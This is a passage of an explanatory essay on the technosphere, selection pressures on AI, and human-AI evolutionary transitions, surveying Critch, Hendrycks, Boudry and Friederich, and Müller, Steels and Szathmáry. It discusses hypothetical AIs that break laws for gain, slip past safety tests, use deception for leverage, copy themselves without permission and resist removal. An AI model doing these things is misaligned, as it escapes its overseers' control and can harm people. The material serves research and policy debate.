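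1. *Inaccessibility.* Large components of the technosphere cannot directly influence the people in it. An electricity grid, for instance, reaches a household through sockets and bills.
2. *Impotence.* Most people cannot significantly influence large technological systems. Mendes (2021), in *Does the Sustainability of the Anthropocene Technosphere Imply an Existential Risk*, notes exceptions, such as saboteurs who black out part of a country.
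3. *Control.* A person cannot control a technological system that has a larger number of behaviours than the person has.
4. *Reciprocity.* People can interact directly only with systems of about their own size, such as a car, and not with a microchip or the whole technosphere.
5. *Performance.* Most people must do at least some work that keeps the technosphere running.
6. *Provision.* The technosphere must provide an environment in which most people can survive and do that work.

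The rule of provision is the most important one for human interests. Haff (2018, section 3.5) illustrates it with a university and a shirt. The university offers students an education and better prospects, but it requires them to pay fees and take examinations, and it may remove those who refuse. The shirt keeps a button in place with strong thread and a buttonhole of the right size, but if the button cracks and falls off, it ends up in the bin. Performance and provision form a loop, in which the parts support the system and the system keeps the parts able to do so.

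The rule offers limited reassurance because it covers only most people and concerns their ability to function, not their happiness. Mendes quotes Haff's remark that, from the technosphere's point of view, people who can't work because they are sick or homeless are "broken parts". The rule also doesn't protect people if the technosphere stops needing their work, a possibility that later arguments about AI and gradual disempowerment depend on.

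The loop between performance and provision has the form that Elster requires, and people can trace it in small cases. A university that treats its students badly enough will lose them and their fees. Haff doesn't trace the loop for the planet as a whole. In his earlier post *3.4 The Rule of Performance*, he concedes that the chains of cause and effect from one student's actions back to her are often impossible to follow in detail. In a comment under the post on provision, he wrote that the technosphere demands human support "for purely ontological reasons", which is the kind of explanation Elster rejected.

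Haff (2023), in *Technosphere*, adds a "rule of agency", under which every system, conscious or not, has the intrinsic purpose of ensuring its own survival. By that standard a shirt has the same purpose, though it does nothing to avoid wearing out. Cohen's defence doesn't help much here because there is only one technosphere, so nobody can compare it with others that neglected their people and collapsed.

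Haff's claim that the technosphere is beyond human control rests largely on the rule of control. The rule resembles Ashby's law but counts all of a system's behaviours, not only the disturbances that would push an outcome off target. It is also about what one person can do. In *The technosphere in Earth system analysis*, Donges, Lucht and colleagues (2017) agree that individuals have little influence over such systems but argue that institutions can redirect them. Governments banned CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer, and Germany chose to abandon nuclear power. Neither decision required anyone to control everything the chemical or electricity industry did. Donges and colleagues also object that Haff's theory seems to give no role to people's ability to think about their relationship to technology and change their behaviour accordingly.

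Haff could reply that refrigerators and German factories kept running on substitutes, so governments changed only parts of the technosphere. He believes that improving human lives requires ever more energy, although no system can increase its energy use forever. If he is right, the technosphere will eventually work against the people in it, and they will be unable to give it up, since he has estimated that the human population would fall to about 10 million without it. But people who want to stop one technology rarely want to lose them all, and people can have a good deal of control over the parts even if they need the whole.

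Even a part of the technosphere may be hard to change because people have a financial interest in keeping it. Donges and colleagues use fossil fuels as an example. A rapid move to renewable energy would make existing investments worthless, so the investors resist it. Much of the public also wants to keep using what they have paid for. These human interests can explain the delay without assuming that the technosphere has interests of its own.

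### How a group can hold a view that most members reject

Institutions can do things that individuals can't, but their decisions don't always match what their members want. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit explain why in *Group Agency* (2011), using a problem about majority voting.

Suppose the three members of a hospital board are considering a new scanner. They agree that the hospital should buy it if and only if patients need it and the hospital can afford it.

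| | Do patients need it? | Can the hospital afford it? | Should the hospital buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brown | Yes | No | No |
| Chen | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's opinions are consistent, but the majority opinions contradict one another. If the board votes on the two reasons and lets the decision follow from them, it buys a scanner that two of its three members oppose. If there is a third requirement, such as having staff to operate the scanner, and each member doubts a different one, all three pass by two votes to one and the board buys a scanner that none of its members wants.

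The board could vote only on the purchase, but it may already have told a donor that patients need the scanner and told its bank that the hospital can afford it. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that a voting procedure can't always give a group a full and consistent set of answers if it accepts any consistent opinions from the members, counts all members equally and treats every question in the same way. To stay consistent, a group must therefore sometimes overrule its majority on a question. List and Pettit conclude that groups can be agents with beliefs and aims of their own, although everything a group does depends on what its members do.

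Elster's objection doesn't apply to the scanner purchase, because the votes and the rule for combining them fully explain it. Nobody has to assume that the board bought the scanner because doing so was good for the board. The example shows that a group's view can differ from its members' views, but not that the group works to preserve itself. The members also keep control, since Brown and Chen can reopen the question or vote to change the procedure, although the patients who have to live with the decision can't.

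### Processes that carry on whoever takes part

The AI researcher Andrew Critch's 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* discusses other outcomes, which may not depend much on any particular group. A *robust agent-agnostic process*, such as a war or an economy, goes on in much the same way whichever people, firms or machines carry out its parts. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped to develop the concept, explains that in such cases looking at roles and the structure of a market, including its monopolies, unions and regulators, is more useful than looking at what a particular firm might do.

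In one of Critch's stories, companies start using AI software to manage themselves. Those that automate almost everything negotiate faster and win more business. Automated companies in materials, construction and utilities increasingly trade with one another, until they form a *production web* that needs nothing from companies outside it. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time people realise what is happening, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies then use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need, although no person or machine planned this.

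Critics asked why a company would behave like this if its AI were loyal to its shareholders. It could be as efficient as its rivals and still spend the proceeds on whatever its owners wanted, presumably including breathable air. Critch answered that competition would gradually weaken the owners' control. At first the automated chief executive checks its decisions with the board. These checks slow the company down, so the board tells it to check less often, even though every board would prefer all companies to slow down together.

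He also warned against treating an almost perfectly loyal AI as a perfectly loyal one. If you multiply 1 by itself a million times, you still get 1, but if you do the same with 0.9999, you get almost zero. The comparison holds only if nobody corrects the errors. A thermostat lets a room get slightly too warm or too cold all day, but the errors don't accumulate because it keeps measuring and adjusting. Whether small faults would ruin the companies' owners therefore depends on whether competition forces boards to give up the checks that would catch those faults. The critics think that looking after human interests would cost a company very little, but Critch thinks the cost could be decisive early on, when companies that ignore those interests can quickly overtake the rest.

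Critch comes closer than Haff to meeting Elster's requirement because he specifies how the loop would work. In his story, companies that drop the checks win contracts, and their rivals either copy them or shrink. Nobody has shown that this pressure is strong enough to produce the outcome he describes. Researchers could start testing this by comparing companies that stop requiring human approval for purchases or prices with similar companies that keep it, over a period long enough for expensive mistakes to show up.

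If the story came true, the owners would die along with everyone else, so their interests couldn't explain the final result. But that result wouldn't require the production web to have interests of its own either. Critch describes the problem as a failure to bargain, much like that of the five rival video sites. He mentions competition law, which legislators can change, as one obstacle because it restricts agreements between rival companies.

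## Evolutionary arguments about whether selection makes machines selfish

In Critch's story, competition spreads the habits that make companies dangerous, because firms that drop their checks win business and others imitate them. Things can also spread without benefiting the people who pass them on. A chain letter promises luck to anyone who posts ten copies and misfortune to anyone who throws it away. The people who copy it lose time and the price of the stamps. The letter spreads because the threat works, and people would probably have thrown away a milder version.

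The biologist Richard Dawkins gave a general account of such cases in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). *Life as a Categorical Information-Handling System* explains that a *replicator* is anything that produces copies of itself while preserving its structure. Dawkins called the bodies that carry replicators *vehicles*. Genes are replicators, and animals are their vehicles. Dawkins proposed that culture also has replicators, which he named *memes*, such as tunes, rituals, beliefs and habits that people copy from one another. The habit of smoking, for example, can spread from friend to friend even though it shortens smokers' lives.

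Dawkins called genes selfish only in the sense that we can predict which ones will become common by asking what gets them copied. An animal that carries selfish genes can still behave unselfishly. A honeybee worker, for example, usually dies after stinging a mammal, but the genes behind this behaviour spread because stinging protects relatives who carry them.

From 2008 onwards, the psychologist Susan Blackmore argued that technology was producing a third kind of replicator, which she first called the "teme" and later the "treme". A treme is digital information that machines copy, vary and select without help from people. Memes depend on human brains, which limits how much harm they can do. Smoking, for example, wouldn't have spread far if it killed every smoker within a week. But information that machines copied by themselves could keep spreading even if it harmed people, as long as the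 machines kept running. Most computer viruses aren't tremes, because they copy themselves without varying and so can't evolve.

### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks that AI will evolve in harmful ways even while people are still building it. His argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) has three premises.

1. AI development meets the conditions for natural selection. Developers build many different AIs, some of them spread more widely than others, and later AIs retain features of the successful ones.
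2. Competition between companies and between states weakens the safety measures that might otherwise decide which AIs spread.
3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. It can produce cooperation in special circumstances, such as between relatives or between animals that repay favours, but those circumstances are unlikely to hold between people and much more capable AIs.
4. The most influential AIs will therefore probably be selfish.

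Hendrycks supports the second premise with a story much like Critch's, in which companies drop their checks on an AI after months without a mistake. In his story, a company gives an AI detailed instructions for writing advertisements. After a year of good work, the company gives it a vaguer instruction to run the next campaign, and later a bank account and the power to hire people. Companies that refuse to hand over this control lose to competitors that do.

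A made-up case illustrates the third premise. Two AI purchasing agents are equally skilled, but one never breaks the law and the other breaks it whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected fine. They make the same choice 99 times out of 100. In the remaining case, the second agent breaks the law and saves its company some money. A manager who compares only the results finds the second agent slightly cheaper and orders more copies of it, without wanting an AI that breaks the law.

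The argument holds only if the fines are small or the offence is hard to detect. If breaking the law costs more than it earns, the two agents behave the same way. If courts hold directors personally responsible, some companies will pay extra for the more scrupulous agent. The argument is therefore strongest where buyers can measure an AI's earnings but can't easily see how it makes them.

Hendrycks also uses "selfish" in a stronger sense than his argument supports. He concludes that the most influential AIs would have no motivation to cooperate with people. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. By that definition, an AI behaves selfishly if it helps people build smarter AIs that happen to be harder to understand. An obedient program with no aims of its own could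 do that. Evidence that companies keep adopting AIs they can't understand would support the claim about influence, but it wouldn't show that the AIs are indifferent to people.

### Who controls reproduction

Dog breeding meets all the conditions in Hendrycks's first premise. Puppies differ in temperament, partly inherit it, and don't get to breed if they bite, so breeding produces tame dogs. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), use examples like this to argue that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" during his argument. He begins with the minimal definition, which covers dog breeding, and ends with conclusions that follow only if nobody is doing the selecting. Hendrycks says in an appendix that the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree,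 but point out that predicting whether a dog will bite requires knowing what its breeder wanted.

One evolutionary argument uses a framework from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argued in 2009 that populations can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In the clearest cases, individuals copy their genes with few errors, those errors supply small variations, and offspring inherit only from their parents. Reproductive success in these cases also depends on an individual's traits rather than luck.

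AI development differs from biological evolution in several ways. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so new variation may come mainly from engineers who make deliberate changes. Developers also borrow ideas from rivals, which mixes lineages, and they sometimes replace a whole design at once. Selection builds complex traits by accumulating small improvements within a lineage, so Boudry and Friederich think it becomes less effective when developers mix lineages or replace whole designs. They consider human foresight the most important difference, because people can predict some of the effects of a change and choose which versions to keep.

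Boudry and Friederich call AI *domesticated* because people control its reproduction. GPT-5 exists because OpenAI decided to build it, not because GPT-4 made slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild. A population goes *feral* when it regains control of its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most of them choose their own mates. Domesticated evolution doesn't guarantee safety, because breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AIs for how well they kill. But Boudry and Friederich expect developers to try to weed out systems that deceive people or seek power, which should put such systems at a disadvantage.

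Boudry and Friederich accept that when many developers compete, the market can produce results that none of its participants wanted. But they deny that this amounts to blind selection, because customers still choose what to buy. They compare AI with aviation, where airlines compete fiercely but flying has become much safer, partly because passengers notice crashes and regulators can ground planes. However, an AI company's failures may be much harder for its customers to notice.

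### What a small market selected for

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, put competing AI agents in a market to see which traits would spread. In each of 25 rounds, 20 agents received an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. All ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the instructions a model receives before its task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. A program replaced each bankrupt agent by choosing one of the five most profitable survivors and having the model write a variation of that agent's prompt.

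In one version of the market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%.

A second version ignored mistakes and charged agents one unit for each token (a short piece of text) they used. In the first round, agents used 309 tokens on average. At that rate, an agent would lose 209 units a round and go bankrupt in the fifth. Prompts that led to shorter answers therefore survived longer, and average use fell to 160 tokens. Accuracy fell to 10%, since the model calculates much less reliably when it writes out less of its working. In a third version, the program removed agents at random, and accuracy rose to 67%, though this rise could have been chance. Rewriting prompts therefore doesn't by itself explain the fall in accuracy.

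Nobody wanted wrong answers, and the agents couldn't have been scheming, because they had no memory and Pilgrim and colleagues never told them how payment worked. The experiment supports Hendrycks's claim that competition can spread a harmful trait without anyone choosing it. But the trait was bad arithmetic rather than a drive for power, and a different payment rule produced accurate agents from the same starting point. Boudry and Friederich could also reply that real customers wouldn't keep buying answers that were wrong nine times out of ten. That is probably true of customers who can check the answers, but people who buy legal or medical advice often can't.

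### Breeding for milk and breeding for intelligence

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels take a position between Hendrycks and his critics. Their paper *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, examines AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. They distinguish *breeder scenarios* (domesticated evolution), in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from *ecosystem scenarios* (feral evolution), in which selection arises in open environments and human control erodes.

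Müller, Steels and Szathmáry doubt that domestication will protect people even while it lasts. People control other animals largely because people are more intelligent, and breeding cows for milk doesn't change that. Developers, however, select AI for intelligence, which reduces the advantage that makes control possible.

In his essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argues that intelligence doesn't make a machine want to escape. Programmers have improved chess computers for decades, and the computers now beat every grandmaster without having become any harder to control. He thinks a desire for dominance has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

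The chess example is weaker than it looks. Boudry and Friederich themselves describe a chess program's goal as narrow and short-sighted, and say the program has no conception of what it is or how it affects the world. They expect companies to build systems that have such a conception, because those systems will be more useful. A better chess program still only chooses moves, but an agent that gets better at running a company's computers also gets better at doing things its owners might not want.

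Sheepdogs are a better comparison. Shepherds bred them partly for cleverness, and they remained obedient because the shepherds also selected for obedience. Developers could do the same with AI if they can measure obedience as well as they measure intelligence. But sheepdogs don't understand that they are being bred, so even this comparison is of little use for predicting the behaviour of AI systems that might understand how they are being selected.

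*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) raises a problem with that measurement. Developers have to judge complex AI by its behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare disasters. Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in ten million uses. A million test runs would have about a 90% chance of missing it, but a billion uses would produce roughly a hundred catastrophes. This is a good reason for caution with any complex AI, including one that engineers designed without any selection. Evolution makes the risk worse only if the rare behaviour also helps the model spread.

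### Many breeders, or none

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also argue that Boudry and Friederich wrongly assume that a central authority controls copying. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone with suitable computers can then copy and alter it. Users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which versions become popular. Müller and his co-authors think this looks more like ecology than husbandry.

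Boudry answers that a population with many breeders is still domesticated. Thousands of farmers in medieval Europe shaped their crops and dogs with no central plan, by keeping the plants and puppies they liked, often without thinking about it. He adds that many breeders with different tastes should make AI less likely to converge on a single selfish type, just as different owners produced both greyhounds and lapdogs.

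He is right that having many selectors is not the same as having none, but their diversity helps only if they want different things. If most companies want AI that costs less and works without supervision, thousands of separate choices will push in the same direction. The danger may not require convergence, since one kind of AI that could copy itself and that people couldn't remove would be a threat even if a hundred other kinds were harmless.

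Having many breeders also weakens human control. A lone breeder who discovers a dangerous trait can stop breeding from the animals that have it. A developer that has published a model can correct its own version but can't make strangers delete their copies. This would still count as domesticated evolution, because people would be choosing the variants, but no one person or company could stop it.

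### Whose aims the selection serves

Selection continues after a company releases a model. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that a company may select for docility, but that platforms then favour whatever keeps users engaged, and criminals favour versions that are good at attacking computers. This later selection could bring back traits the company had removed.

Boudry accepts that people can breed AI for bad purposes, but sees no point in calling the resulting AI selfish. Tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive because they wanted profit, and we can explain that without blind evolution. He and Friederich make the same argument about cocker spaniels. The spaniels have floppy ears because people like them, and saying that the spaniels' genes manipulate people into copying them adds nothing to that explanation. Boudry and Friederich think that talk of selfish replicators becomes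 useful when nobody is choosing deliberately, as when people pass on an earworm or a superstition.

Müller and his co-authors ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis to contain more of its active drug. The growers' aims are enough to explain this case, since they wanted a stronger drug and got one. Users may have become worse off, but that would be a conflict between growers and users, and explaining it doesn't require the plant to have interests of its own.

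The arithmetic market is harder to classify. Pilgrim and colleagues chose to charge for tokens, so people set the selection pressure, but nobody aimed for low accuracy. It spread because it went together with something the market did reward. Biologists call such features *correlated traits*. For example, selecting chickens for very fast growth has also given many of them bad legs. "Domesticated" means that people control the breeding, but they can still get traits they don't want.

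Owners who discover a correlated trait may be able to control it by changing what they reward, as poultry breeders have done by also selecting for leg health. As with the video site, the owners' aims would no longer explain the trait only if it kept returning after such changes. Neither side in this debate offers a case of this involving AI.

### When control selects for escape

Antibiotics kill most bacteria in an infection, but the few that survive are often resistant to the drug. If they multiply, the next infection is harder to treat. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think imperfect control of evolving AI would have the same effect, because each attempt to remove the AI would leave behind the versions best at avoiding removal.

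The same thing could begin inside a laboratory. Suppose that 10 of 100 candidate models will break rules when doing so benefits them, and a safety test catches 8 of them. Discarding those 8 cuts the proportion of rule-breakers from 10% to about 2% (2 of 92), but the test can't catch the remaining 2. If rule-breaking improves performance and developers build each new generation from the best performers, the descendants of those 2 may become common, and repeating the test won't stop them. They will stay rare if rule-breaking brings no advantage.

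Boudry and Friederich object that such arguments assume the selfishness they should explain, since an AI must already be selfish to hide its selfishness. That is a fair reply to stories in which an AI works out which traits its breeders want and pretends to have them. But it doesn't apply to the two models in the example, which may have passed the test by accident, just as bacteria resist antibiotics without intending to.

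Their second objection is better. For evolution to produce deception, the behavior would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. Developers who notice it can write another test, just as doctors who see drug resistance can switch to another drug. Boudry adds that laboratories respond to apparent deception by retraining their models, so it currently puts a model at a disadvantage. He thinks much of this apparent deception occurs because models are good at continuing stories, so a model given a scenario about a rogue AI produces what a rogue AI might say.

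This may explain where the behaviour comes from, but Müller and colleagues argue that its origin doesn't matter much. Deception that emerged from training would still give an AI leverage over people, which the AI might use to gain the ability to copy itself. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on evolution having produced the deception. Evolution would begin later, once the copies started to vary and compete.

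### How close AI is to going feral

According to Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, Boudry's letter to the *Proceedings*, *Domesticated, not feral*, accepts that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but calls their view of how close it is "overstated". Their original paper had warned of a "Wuhan moment". Boudry thought this a bad comparison because the coronavirus's lineage had been evolving in wild animals for a very long time, whereas people have controlled AI throughout its history. Müller and colleagues answered in July that he had misread them. They meant that experts knew before the pandemic how such viruses might reach people, and that stricter rules could have closed those routes.

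Müller and his co-authors see the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves, as a step towards open-ended evolution. Boudry replies that its agents reproduce according to their scores on tests that people chose. Müller and his co-authors also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without permission, but concede that evolution didn't produce this ability. Copying is only one of the conditions for selection, and a system that makes perfect copies of itself doesn't evolve, because the copies don't vary. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that people will decide, at least initially, which AI lineages get computing resources.

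The July 2026 answer relies partly on the precautionary principle. Because some experts think human society could collapse, Müller and colleagues say the only acceptable policy is to prepare for the worst outcome experts consider possible. This is a reason to act before the evidence is complete, but it doesn't show that feral AI is near. The version they quote, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, also refers to "cost-effective measures". A ban on AI that copies itself without permission would be a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent. Absolute central control over every copy of every model would be a far greater burden, and the worst case alone isn't enough to decide whether it is worth it.

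Despite his letter's reassuring title, Boudry finds it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral, through an accident or deliberate release. He also agrees that such systems would be very hard to eradicate, because attempts to destroy them would favour the hardest to find. But he expects obedient AIs to help hunt the feral ones, in an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a catastrophe. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely eat all their prey.

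Those examples are only partly reassuring. A parasite that kills every host dies too, so the comparison holds only if feral AI continues to need people, for instance to run power stations. Predators have also exterminated prey that had never met them before. For example, feral cats helped wipe out many birds on islands where people had introduced cats. Boudry mentions that early humans drove large animals to extinction, but thinks feral AI would be different because it would have to compete with benign, domesticated AI. It is unclear whether the domesticated AI would win.

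Machines may not need superior intelligence to cause harm. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no mind but changes the behaviour of the mammals it infects. Feral evolution could similarly produce programs that are good at exploiting people and not much else. In Tierra, an early digital world in which short programs competed for memory and processing time, parasites appeared even though the programs were far simpler than any modern AI.

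### What would settle it

Although the titles of their letters suggest more disagreement, Boudry and Müller's group both think that feral evolution would be dangerous, that AI has not yet reached it, and that governments should prevent self-replicating AI from spreading in the wild. Hendrycks disagrees with Boudry more than Müller's group does, because he thinks competition between companies is already enough to select for selfishness.

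Part of the dispute continues because nobody has agreed on what would count as getting closer. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, published eight days after the answer to Boudry, propose that regulators check five properties:

- whether the system can create new copies or instances of itself;
- whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next;
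- whether it has ways of varying them, for instance by rewriting its own instructions;
- whether rewards, popularity or survival favour some variants over others;
- whether it can act on the outside world, for example through a browser or rented computers.

They also want developers to record what each version inherited from earlier ones, and to release only systems that stay within set limits, such as not renting computers without human approval.

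Rana and Singh's list works best when regulators consider the properties together. The arithmetic market had new instances, inheritance, variation and selection, but it posed no danger because its agents could only submit a number. An ordinary AI assistant with a browser can take many more actions, but may have none of the other properties. Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but their proposed release conditions are prohibitions and required safeguards, such as shutdown tests, without numbers. They don't say how many generations of unsupervised copying, or how much variation, should trigger an investigation.

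Even without agreed numbers, the lineage records could help test Hendrycks's claim. Researchers could follow families of commercial models over many releases and measure deception and resistance to shutdown with hidden tests that developers never use to choose between versions. If these traits became more common on the hidden tests while scores on the developers' own tests improved, domesticated evolution would be selecting for concealment. The case would be stronger if versions with the traits also left more descendants than otherwise similar versions without them. If the traits became rarer on both sets of tests, Boudry and Friederich's comparison with dogs would look about right.

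*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, an essay by a biologist, holds that computers can't evolve into humanity's successors unless they learn to replicate entirely without human help and keep getting better at it. The improvement is the important part, because an AI that copies itself onto a stranger's computer has escaped but may be no better at escaping than its ancestor was. To show feral evolution, investigators would need to find a line of copies outside anyone's control in which later generations spread faster or survived removal more often than earlier ones, because of changes that no person had made or selected.

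## Whether humans and machines could become one evolutionary unit

If AI went feral, it would form a population separate from people, and the two might compete. Some biologists have considered a different outcome, in which people and AI become so dependent on each other that natural selection acts on them together, as it does on a single organism.

Two kinds of organism became one evolutionary unit in the ancestry of every animal and plant. Most human cells contain mitochondria, which supply the bulk of their energy. Mitochondria descend from free-living bacteria, one of which ended up inside another microbe, an archaeon, more than a billion years ago. Until then each could reproduce without the other, but now a mitochondrion reproduces only inside a cell, and a woman's mitochondria reach the next generation only if she has children.

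If humans and machines became one evolutionary unit, biologists would call it a *major transition in individuality*. In such a transition, units that once reproduced separately come to reproduce only as parts of a whole, and the wholes then vary, reproduce and pass on their traits. This is how genes joined into chromosomes and single cells into animals. Eörs Szathmáry, who set out the general theory with John Maynard Smith in 1995, has also warned that evolvable AI could bring a new "major transition", but in remarks quoted by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, he means that AI would replace or dominate people. His warning belongs to the dispute over selfish AI, because in a transition in individuality people would survive as parts of a larger whole.

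### Why the parts have to share a fate

*Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (Bourke, 2023) describes two kinds of transition. In a *fraternal* transition, relatives join together, as in an animal's body, where all the cells descend from one fertilised egg. In an *egalitarian* transition, the partners are unrelated, as the archaeon and the bacterium were, and despite the name they don't necessarily end up equal.

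Both kinds face the problem that a part might leave more descendants by exploiting the whole than by serving it. Among relatives, Hamilton's rule says when selection favours helping:

b × r_sib > c × r_off

Here *b* is the number of extra siblings that the helper's work makes possible, *c* is the number of its own offspring it gives up, and the two *r* terms are its relatedness to those siblings and offspring. In a body, both *r* terms are 1 because the cells are genetically identical. A cell that gives up 10 offspring so that its parent can produce 12 more cells therefore leaves more copies of its genes, and it would gain nothing by rebelling.

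Unrelated partners have a relatedness of about zero, so kin selection can't favor any help between them. Their interests coincide only if they reproduce together. If a bacterium passes only from a mother to her young, for example, a strain that makes its host sterile will die out with her. But a strain that can also spread when the host coughs can severely harm the host and still flourish. *Evolutionary Connectionism* identifies the change from partners that can spread separately to partners that reproduce only together as the kind that egalitarian transitions involve.

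Even then, some conflict remains. In most species, offspring get their mitochondria from only one parent. If both parents contributed, a type that multiplied faster but harmed the cell could crowd out the other.

### An outside rule that joins two lineages

Paul Rainey, a biologist at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, thinks that circumstances can impose a shared fate on things with no tendency to join. He calls such circumstances a *scaffold*. He illustrates this in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) with an experiment on two strains of a bacterium, identical except that one glowed red and the other green.

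His colleagues put equal mixtures into 60 small wells, where they looked yellow. Every 48 hours, they discarded the 30 communities furthest from an even mixture and started two new ones from small samples of each of the others. In a comparison group, they chose the survivors at random. Green cells grew slightly faster, and after 35 rounds they had taken over every community in the comparison group. Both colours persisted where the experimenters selected for yellow.

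The experiment shows that selection on groups can hold back a part that would otherwise take over. It doesn't show two lineages becoming one, since the experimenters joined the strains and either could have lived without the other. Rainey predicts from mathematical models that the strains would eventually evolve their own ways of keeping the mixture even. *Individuality Through Ecology* also notes that, with one exception, work on scaffolding has concerned fraternal transitions, whereas people and AI would need an egalitarian one.

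For people, Rainey proposes that the scaffold could be a law requiring everyone to carry an AI device and parents to copy their device's contents to their children's devices. Children already resemble their parents biologically, and the law would make their AI resemble their parents' AI too. If some combinations of person and AI led to more surviving children, those combinations would spread. Rainey expects people to become more dependent on their devices over the generations, until the arrangement would continue without the law.

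He considers this "imminently realizable", partly because parents already hand down phones with their apps and data. He also worries that a government or religious group would tamper with what children inherit. Its aims would then explain much of what the AI did, and other people would control those carrying the devices.

### Three routes, and which ones make an individual

Rainey returned to the subject with Michael Hochberg of the University of Montpellier in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*. In the opening, which Bownds (2025) reproduces under the same title, they imagine a worldwide AI that is "diffuse in structure, nonreplicating, yet unified in function". It would advise people, coordinate what they do and rewrite its own code in response to the results. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*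 (2025), Rainey and Hochberg see early signs in AI's influence on whom people date and which jobs they get, and in people's reliance on it to remember and decide things.

These are signs of dependence, which is not enough to make a new individual. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) responds to Rainey and Hochberg with the example of a navigation system that a driver can't do without but that remains an external aid. Shi also distinguishes evolutionary individuals, which reproduce as a unit, from cognitive ones, which think as a unit. A person and an AI might form either kind without forming the other.

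Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) lists the worldwide AI as one of three possible routes. "Autogenic" means that a lineage produces the new component itself, as people produce AI, instead of merging with an outsider.

A persistent AI that doesn't reproduce can still change cumulatively, because companies retrain it and keep the improvements. It can alter which people do well, and institutions might even allow people to have children only in conjunction with a particular AI. But no pairing of human and AI has descendants, so such an AI doesn't by itself produce a new evolutionary individual.

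In a partnership between people and replicating AI, the AI systems have their own lines of descent and people come to depend on them, much as hosts depend on useful microbes. The two lineages could form a new individual if they became reliably coupled. Rainey expects conflicts, which the partners would have to contain by punishing cheats or choosing other partners. An AI that could also copy itself to strangers could spread beyond its partner's descendants, as a bacterium does when its host coughs.

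In the 2023 arrangement, children receive AI derived from their parents' AI as part of their development. Rainey regards this as the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition, because the human and AI together would have parents and offspring. The AI wouldn't have to enter human DNA, as long as some stable rule ensured that it passed down through the family.

### When a lineage turns on its host

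A component that starts inside a lineage can also escape from it. Rainey's example is transmissible cancer. An ordinary tumour dies with its host, but a few have become able to move to new hosts. One passes between dogs when they mate, and all its cells descend from a single dog that died thousands of years ago. Others spread among Tasmanian devils, which infect each other by biting, and among shellfish. These tumours have accumulated mutations and undergone natural selection for many generations, as parasites do.

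The first tumour cell in each line came from a body whose cells had almost perfectly matching interests. Its descendants became harmful because they no longer depended on their host having offspring. By the same reasoning, AI's human origin wouldn't keep its interests aligned with ours. That alignment would depend on whether an AI could keep spreading after the people using it had come to harm.

In experiments with microbes that form mats, some mutant cells exploit the mat without helping to hold it together. Under suitable conditions, those same cells can disperse and start new mats, acting somewhat like eggs or seeds. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* uses this to argue that a lineage that exploits the whole may become part of its life cycle rather than escape. In those experiments, however, researchers or the environment set the conditions that favored cooperation.

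### What the parts give up

If a transition succeeds, the parts' reproductive interests largely converge, because none can leave descendants unless the whole does. Interests can still diverge in the sense defined at the start, which depends on whether people are worse off by their own standards, not on how many descendants they leave. An AI that steered couples who wanted two children into having five would spread well under Rainey's law, whatever those couples thought of the result.

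The parts also lose independence. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) observes that lower-level units have repeatedly become simpler during major transitions. When two microbes formed the complex cell, the archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, while the bacterium lost most of its genes and became the mitochondrion. Rainey warns that people could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, if AI were better placed to coordinate the whole.

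In the Max Planck Institute's account, Hochberg says that such a change would not necessarily be threatening, since earlier transitions also involved a loss of autonomy and led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. But complexity and stability are properties of the whole, and people, unlike mitochondria, can mind their position within it. In a 2023 paper, Rainey considers a transition in which human groups reproduce like beehives, with most people serving as sterile helpers. He calls it "truly horrific" from the standpoint of people alive today, but considers it extremely unlikely.

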